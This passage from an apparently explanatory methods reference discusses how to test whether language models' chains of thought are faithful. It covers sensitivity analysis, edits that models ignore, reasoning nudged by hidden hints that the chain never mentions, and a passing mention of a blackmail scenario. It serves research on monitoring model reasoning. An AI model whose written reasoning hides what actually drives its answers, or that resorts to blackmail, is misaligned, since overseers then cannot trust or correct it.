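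They also found that the simulated difference between the parties had the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications. But on the questions they considered well posed, the simulated difference was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the difference among real respondents. An effect's direction can therefore be consistent across specifications even when its estimated size is far off.

### What the shares depend on

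Variance shares depend on which options researchers list. If Lanham and colleagues had left out AQuA, the share for the type of test would have risen from 8% to 21%, and if they had also left out LogiQA, it would have been 40%. The average gap between the tests would have stayed at about 0.08 in both cases, because only the variance between tasks would have shrunk. Researchers should therefore report the gaps in their original units next to the shares.

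Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of variance in a safety benchmark scored by three language models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. All the terms that involved judges added up to 73%, and dropping one judge at a time moved this total to between 68% and 83%. Judge-related terms therefore accounted for most of the variance whichever judge was dropped, but their exact share is uncertain.

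Sampling noise also inflates the shares. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) notes that the variance between estimated averages includes the sampling variance of each average, which falls with more samples. The shares add up to 100% even when all the variance is noise. For 12 sets of runs that combine two replacement rules, two temperatures and three wordings, independent noise alone would on average put 7/11 of the variance, or 64%, into interactions. Researchers could easily mistake that for evidence that the effect of one choice depends on the others.

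Researchers can roughly correct for noise by subtracting the variance it would produce alone. If each of the 12 estimates has an independent standard error of 2 points, noise contributes about 4 × 11/12 = 3.7 to their variance. If the observed variance is 9, about 41% of it is noise. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the formula for omega squared, a less biased version of eta squared that makes a similar subtraction. Omega squared requires an estimate of the error. A grid with one number per cell doesn't provide one, so researchers have to get it from repeated runs or by resampling the questions.

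Noise accounts for about 0.5% of the variance in Young's ten rates if the chains are treated as independent, and even several times that would matter little. Lanham and colleagues published no standard errors, but their interaction is tiny, which suggests little independent noise. If all of it were noise, the independent part of each score's standard error would be only about 0.015. This estimate leaves out noise that affects both tests alike, such as an unusual sample of questions.

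A large share does not show which option is right. Swapping the names of Young's two classifiers would leave every share unchanged, so the shares cannot show which is more accurate. Messing makes the same point about judges and says that finding the best one requires gold-standard labels. Averaging over judges would reduce the variance, but the average is meaningful only if they all apply the same standard.

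Averages can also hide a rare but severe effect. Rewolinski and colleagues simulated 12 choices with two options each. One choice lowered accuracy by 30 points, but only when six others took particular values, which happened in 32 of the 4,096 combinations. That choice ranked last by average variance and first by the largest change it could cause. The largest change is more useful for judging whether a selective researcher could have reversed a conclusion.

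Despite these limits, the shares can help researchers decide how to allocate their runs. A result proved by Sobol′ implies that if a choice's total index is 2% and researchers fix it at a randomly chosen option, there is at least an even chance that the resulting error is below 6% of the variance. A low first-order index gives no such assurance, as the hurricane damage option shows. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the main choices. On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination, with repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

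Rewolinski and colleagues suggest testing reasoning more directly by treating the steps of a chain of thought as the choices and measuring which ones lead to a given behaviour. Two versions of each of the four lines about the pens would give only 16 chains. But a line that continues from "four groups cost £8" may make no sense after a different second line, so many of the 16 would be off-policy text. A chain of 20 steps, with two versions of each, would have more than a million combinations.

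## Checking assumptions that no specification varies

Suppose researchers edit one step in many chains of thought, and the estimated effect is between 9 and 12 percentage points in all 48 specifications. The curve is nearly flat, and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the model ignored half of the edits in every specification, the true effect would be about twice as large, and the curve would not show it.

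Researchers can look for such shared errors with calculations, or with extra tests in which they know the right result in advance.

### Hidden confounding

Statisticians developed many of these calculations for hidden confounding, in which an unmeasured factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The study adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. Mothers who smoke may breastfeed less, and their smoke may harm their babies' lungs.

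Suppose the hidden factor is *r* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *t*. It can then inflate the observed ratio by at most

*B* = *rt*/(*r* + *t* − 1).

If smoking were twice as common among the formula-feeding mothers and quadrupled the risk, *B* would be 8/5 = 1.6, and the true ratio would be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) derives this bound without assuming that only one hidden factor exists or that it has only two values.

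The E-value is the smallest value that *r* and *t* would both need to have to explain away an observed ratio *RR* completely:

E = *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)).

The E-value is about 7.3 for a ratio of 3.9, and 3.0 for a ratio of 1.8, the lower end of the study's confidence interval. The E-value covers only confounding, so a study with a high one can still have measurement error or a biased sample.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, developed a similar check for mediation, in which a cause works through an intermediate step. In their example, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report seemed to make students less tolerant of the Klan by raising their concern for order,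 and the estimated effect through that concern was −0.51 on a seven-point scale. But because the experimenters could randomly assign only the reports, and not the concern, students' political views might have influenced both their concern and their tolerance.

Imai and colleagues represent such influences by ρ, the correlation between the unexplained parts of the intermediate step and of the outcome. The usual estimate assumes that ρ is zero. When they recalculated it for other values, the effect stayed negative unless ρ was below −0.68. By their formula, a hidden factor could make ρ that low only if it explained at least 0.68², or 46%, of the remaining variance in both concern and tolerance, although they report a threshold of 27.7%. The data contain no information about ρ, so readers have to judge which values are plausible.

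### Where confounding affects tests of reasoning

Hidden confounding is not the main threat in an ordinary test of written reasoning. Researchers decide which runs have their reasoning edited, and what the model writes next depends only on the text so far and random sampling. If researchers can see and replay all of that text, the edited and control runs start from the same state, so no hidden factor can influence both the edit and the answer.

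The problem returns when researchers have only logs, or when a company hides or summarises its model's reasoning. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests when the summary of its reasoning mentions a safety rule, and 10% when it doesn't. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calculates the E-value from the ratio of the two rates. Here the ratio is 3, which gives an E-value of 5.4. That would be fairly reassuring in a study of breastfeeding, but it isn't here, because dangerous requests could easily be ten times as common among the conversations that mention a rule, and the model could be ten times as likely to refuse them. The mention itself might then have no effect.

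The E-value also depends on which outcome researchers count. If a model is right 80% of the time with a checking step and 60% without one, the ratio of right answers gives an E-value of 2.0. The ratio of wrong answers, 40% to 20%, gives 3.4.

Confounding can affect visible reasoning too if researchers only observe it. Macar and colleagues gave a model job applicants' CVs that differed only in the candidate's name. Using regression, they estimated that an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men passed through the sentences the model wrote. The researchers had chosen the names but not the sentences, so an earlier sentence could have influenced both a later one and the decision. In one extreme case, a sentence stating that the answer was no went with a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined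 the decision.

The method of Imai and colleagues would not solve this problem because it covers only hidden factors that come before the treatment. Here the treatment is the name, and the earlier sentences come after the name. Resampling works better when researchers can replay the text, and Macar and colleagues used it to measure the effects of individual kinds of sentence.

### Edits that the model ignores

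Imai and colleagues also assume that the outcome responds to an intermediate step in the same way whether someone set its value or it arose naturally. This assumption causes more trouble in tests of reasoning. A model has no record of who wrote a line, so it would respond to "four groups cost £9" in the same way whether a researcher inserted the line or the model wrote it. But the model would hardly ever write that line, and its response to an obvious mistake may reveal little about how it uses the correct £8.

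In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this problem. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in writing. They changed one digit in a step, for example from "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", and checked whether the next number changed to match. In the step they studied most closely, it did in 21.1% of cases.

They then controlled the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word. When they forced it to use the attention patterns from unedited problems, the next number followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other edited problems, the rate was 14.7%, so forcing the attention does not by itself explain the increase. The model apparently draws less on a number that looks wrong. The effect was weaker in most other steps, and the model does not normally run with forced attention,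 so 73.3% may not be the rate at which it relies on its own numbers.

A tipping-point calculation shows how much ignored edits could matter. Suppose the model ignores a share *s* of the edits and answers in those runs as it would have in a control run. The edit has its full effect in the other runs. Then

true effect = observed effect/(1 − *s*).

| Share of edits ignored | True effect if the observed effect is 0.10 |
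| --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 |
| One quarter | 0.13 |
| One half | 0.20 |
| Two thirds | 0.30 |

In the invented example near the start of this reference, the lowest estimate was 10 points for off-policy edits and 30 points for on-policy ones. Ignored edits could explain this whole 20-point gap only if the model ignored two thirds of the off-policy edits and none of the on-policy ones.

Whether two thirds is plausible depends on the task. If the full effect in the addition problems is 73.3%, the observed 21.1% implies that the model ignored 71% of the edits. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that 24.5% to 27.6% of off-policy sentences had no immediate effect on the model's plan, compared with 11.4% of on-policy ones. If the model ignored a quarter of the edits, correcting for that would raise the estimate from 0.10 to only 0.13. But Macar and colleagues looked only at the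 text around each insertion, and a model can change its plan briefly and then return to it.

The calculation is especially useful for claims that an effect is negligible. In an earlier example, the estimate was 1 point and its interval reached 4.3 points, below the threshold of 5. If the model ignored more than about 14% of the edits, the corrected interval would extend beyond 5 points and the claim would fail.

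Dividing by 1 − *s* assumes that the model is equally likely to ignore edits to important and unimportant steps. If it mostly ignores edits to unimportant steps, those edits would have had little effect anyway, so the correction overstates the true effect.

### Edits that disrupt the model

An edit can also change an answer because it interrupts the text, which makes the observed effect too large. A negative control can measure this. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations*, a study of dementia in British medical records, used a similar comparison, repeating its analysis of shingles vaccination with flu vaccination. If people who accept vaccines are generally healthier, both vaccines should appear to protect against dementia. The flu vaccine is a true negative control only if it does not itself affect dementia.

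Researchers can use a paraphrase to estimate how often editing a reasoning step changes the answer even when the step's meaning stays the same. Suppose the answer changes in 25% of runs with a false step, 13% with a reworded step and 10% of control runs. The false step appears to add 15 percentage points, but 3 of those come from rewording alone, which leaves 12. If the model also ignores half of the false steps, the corrected effect is 12/0.5 = 24 points. Disruption from editing raises the estimate and ignored edits lower it, so correcting for only one of them can move the estimate further from the true effect.

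The paraphrase has to resemble the false step in everything except meaning. Researchers should put both in the same place, keep them about the same length, have the same model write them, and treat the text after each one the same way. They should also check that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, since one that drops a number would make the disruption look larger than it is.

A paraphrase contains no mistake, so it cannot show how the model reacts to one. Researchers could test this by adding a false detail that doesn't affect the answer. For example, if the question describes the pens as blue, the edited step could call them green. The colour doesn't affect the price, so any extra changes in the answer would come from the presence of an error.

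Researchers can also use negative controls inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, to find the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer. Removing the same number of other active features at random had almost no effect, and neither did removing a random set that caused a disturbance of the same size.

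These controls are good evidence that general damage doesn't explain the drop in probability. They are weaker evidence that the features matter because the reasoning shares them, since removing the same number of the most active features lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones.

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Researchers can avoid much of the problem with unnatural text by using reasoning the model wrote itself. Macar and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 40 questions on which a professor hint favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that chain, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences,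 then the first three, and so on.

As Macar and colleagues moved more of the chain into a prompt without the hint, the share of runs that ended in the hinted answer increased, usually gradually rather than at any one sentence. They conclude that a hint nudges many small decisions during the reasoning. Because the hint is absent from the new prompt, the moved text alone can lead the model to the hinted answer.

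The gradual rise is weaker evidence of nudging, because the researchers selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose the model chooses B 20% of the time without a hint. If researchers resample after each sentence of a chain that ended in B, the share of B answers will start at 20% and end near 100%, even though there was no hint. They would need to repeat the test with unhinted chains that ended in the same answer and compare the two curves. Another of their results avoids this problem because it covers all the chains. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

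Zaman and Srivastava moved whole chains and separated two effects. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees prompt *x* followed by reasoning *c*. The subscript *h* marks a prompt that contains the hint, or reasoning written in response to it. Then

direct effect = *p*(*xₕ*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *cₕ*) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint, 0.50 with only the hinted reasoning, and 0.90 with both. The direct effect (0.20) and the indirect effect (0.40) add up to 0.60, but the total effect is 0.80 because the hint and the reasoning reinforce each other. So it would be wrong to report that the reasoning carries exactly half of the influence.

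The shift described near the start of this reference is this indirect effect. It appeared for every small model and task with the professor hint. Metadata hints mostly affected answers directly, while black squares mostly affected them through the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava studied only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, which makes a positive indirect effect likely. In these cases, the original reasoning led to one answer and the hinted reasoning to another. If the reasoning ends by stating its answer, the model may just copy it. Cutting both versions of the reasoning before they state an answer would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning itself. Zaman and Srivastava also report that hinted reasoning lowers the probability of the other options, but this is largely the same result, because raising the probability of one option usually lowers that of the others.

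More surprisingly, Qwen-3-32B's indirect effect with metadata hints was negative on both sets of questions. Reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed, which copying a stated answer cannot explain. The hint must have influenced those answers mainly other than through the written reasoning.

### Testing the tests on known answers

None of these checks shows whether a test can distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Researchers need cases in which they already know which explanation is faithful to check that. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) created such cases by changing the facts a model has learned.

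Suppose the question is whether Paris is the capital of France. The researchers make two versions of a model, one that treats Berlin as the capital and one that treats London as the capital. Both answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A test succeeds on a pair of explanations if it gives the faithful one a higher score. Its overall result is the share of pairs it gets right, which would be 0.50 by guessing.

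The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), followed by Gemma 2 (9 billion). The last test, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the question that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation.

| Test | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
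| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No test was significantly better than guessing on every task. On counting questions with Gemma, truncation, filler and inserted mistakes each identified the right explanation in fewer than half of the pairs. A researcher who didn't know which explanations were right might have taken the agreement among these three tests as a sign of robustness. Comparing the tests' results with known answers reveals their shared error, which a specification curve cannot do.

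The paraphrase test was the most consistent, with results significantly above 0.50 in five of the eight cases. But it may have succeeded only because answers were more stable after the faithful explanation, whatever the edit. In a separate comparison using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, paraphrase scored 0.936 on counting and filler scored 0.084. Greater stability would produce both results, because the paraphrase test gives an explanation a high score if the edit barely changes the probability of the answer, while the filler test gives a high score if the edit changes it a lot.

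Such stability may arise because the researchers in these experiments changed the model's beliefs by stating the new fact in the prompt. An explanation that contradicts the prompt may make the model less certain, and replacing it with dots would remove the contradiction. The model may not need the faithful explanation, because it can answer from the fact in the prompt.

The results also depended on who wrote the explanations. The explanations used for the table are synthetic, written to match each planted fact. When Qwen wrote its own, the fact-checking scores fell from 0.752 to 0.504 for truncation and from 0.824 to 0.475 for filler, while the paraphrase score hardly changed. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of fact-checking results and regard synthetic explanations as a strong alternative. But that correlation comes from two further tests that scored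 close to zero in both sets, and across the other six results it is about −0.40.

Those two tests scored near zero largely because they give yes-or-no verdicts, and a pair counts as a failure when both explanations get the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each explanation would give the faithful one the better verdict only 25% of the time, so 0.50 is the wrong baseline. When the researchers scored truncation as yes or no, its score on fact checking fell from 0.752 to 0.030.

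The known answers are not always certain either. If a change of belief has worked, the faithful explanation should usually be less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. For analogies, this was true less than half the time, so the analogy column is weak evidence about the tests.

Researchers can use the same approach to choose specifications before their main test. They could run each specification on a few hundred pairs and drop any that does no better than guessing. With 200 pairs, a specification must score about 0.57 to be significantly above 0.50. The pairs should resemble the main test as closely as possible, with explanations the model wrote itself and questions it cannot answer without reasoning. A specification that works on one planted fact may fail on reasoning several pages long.
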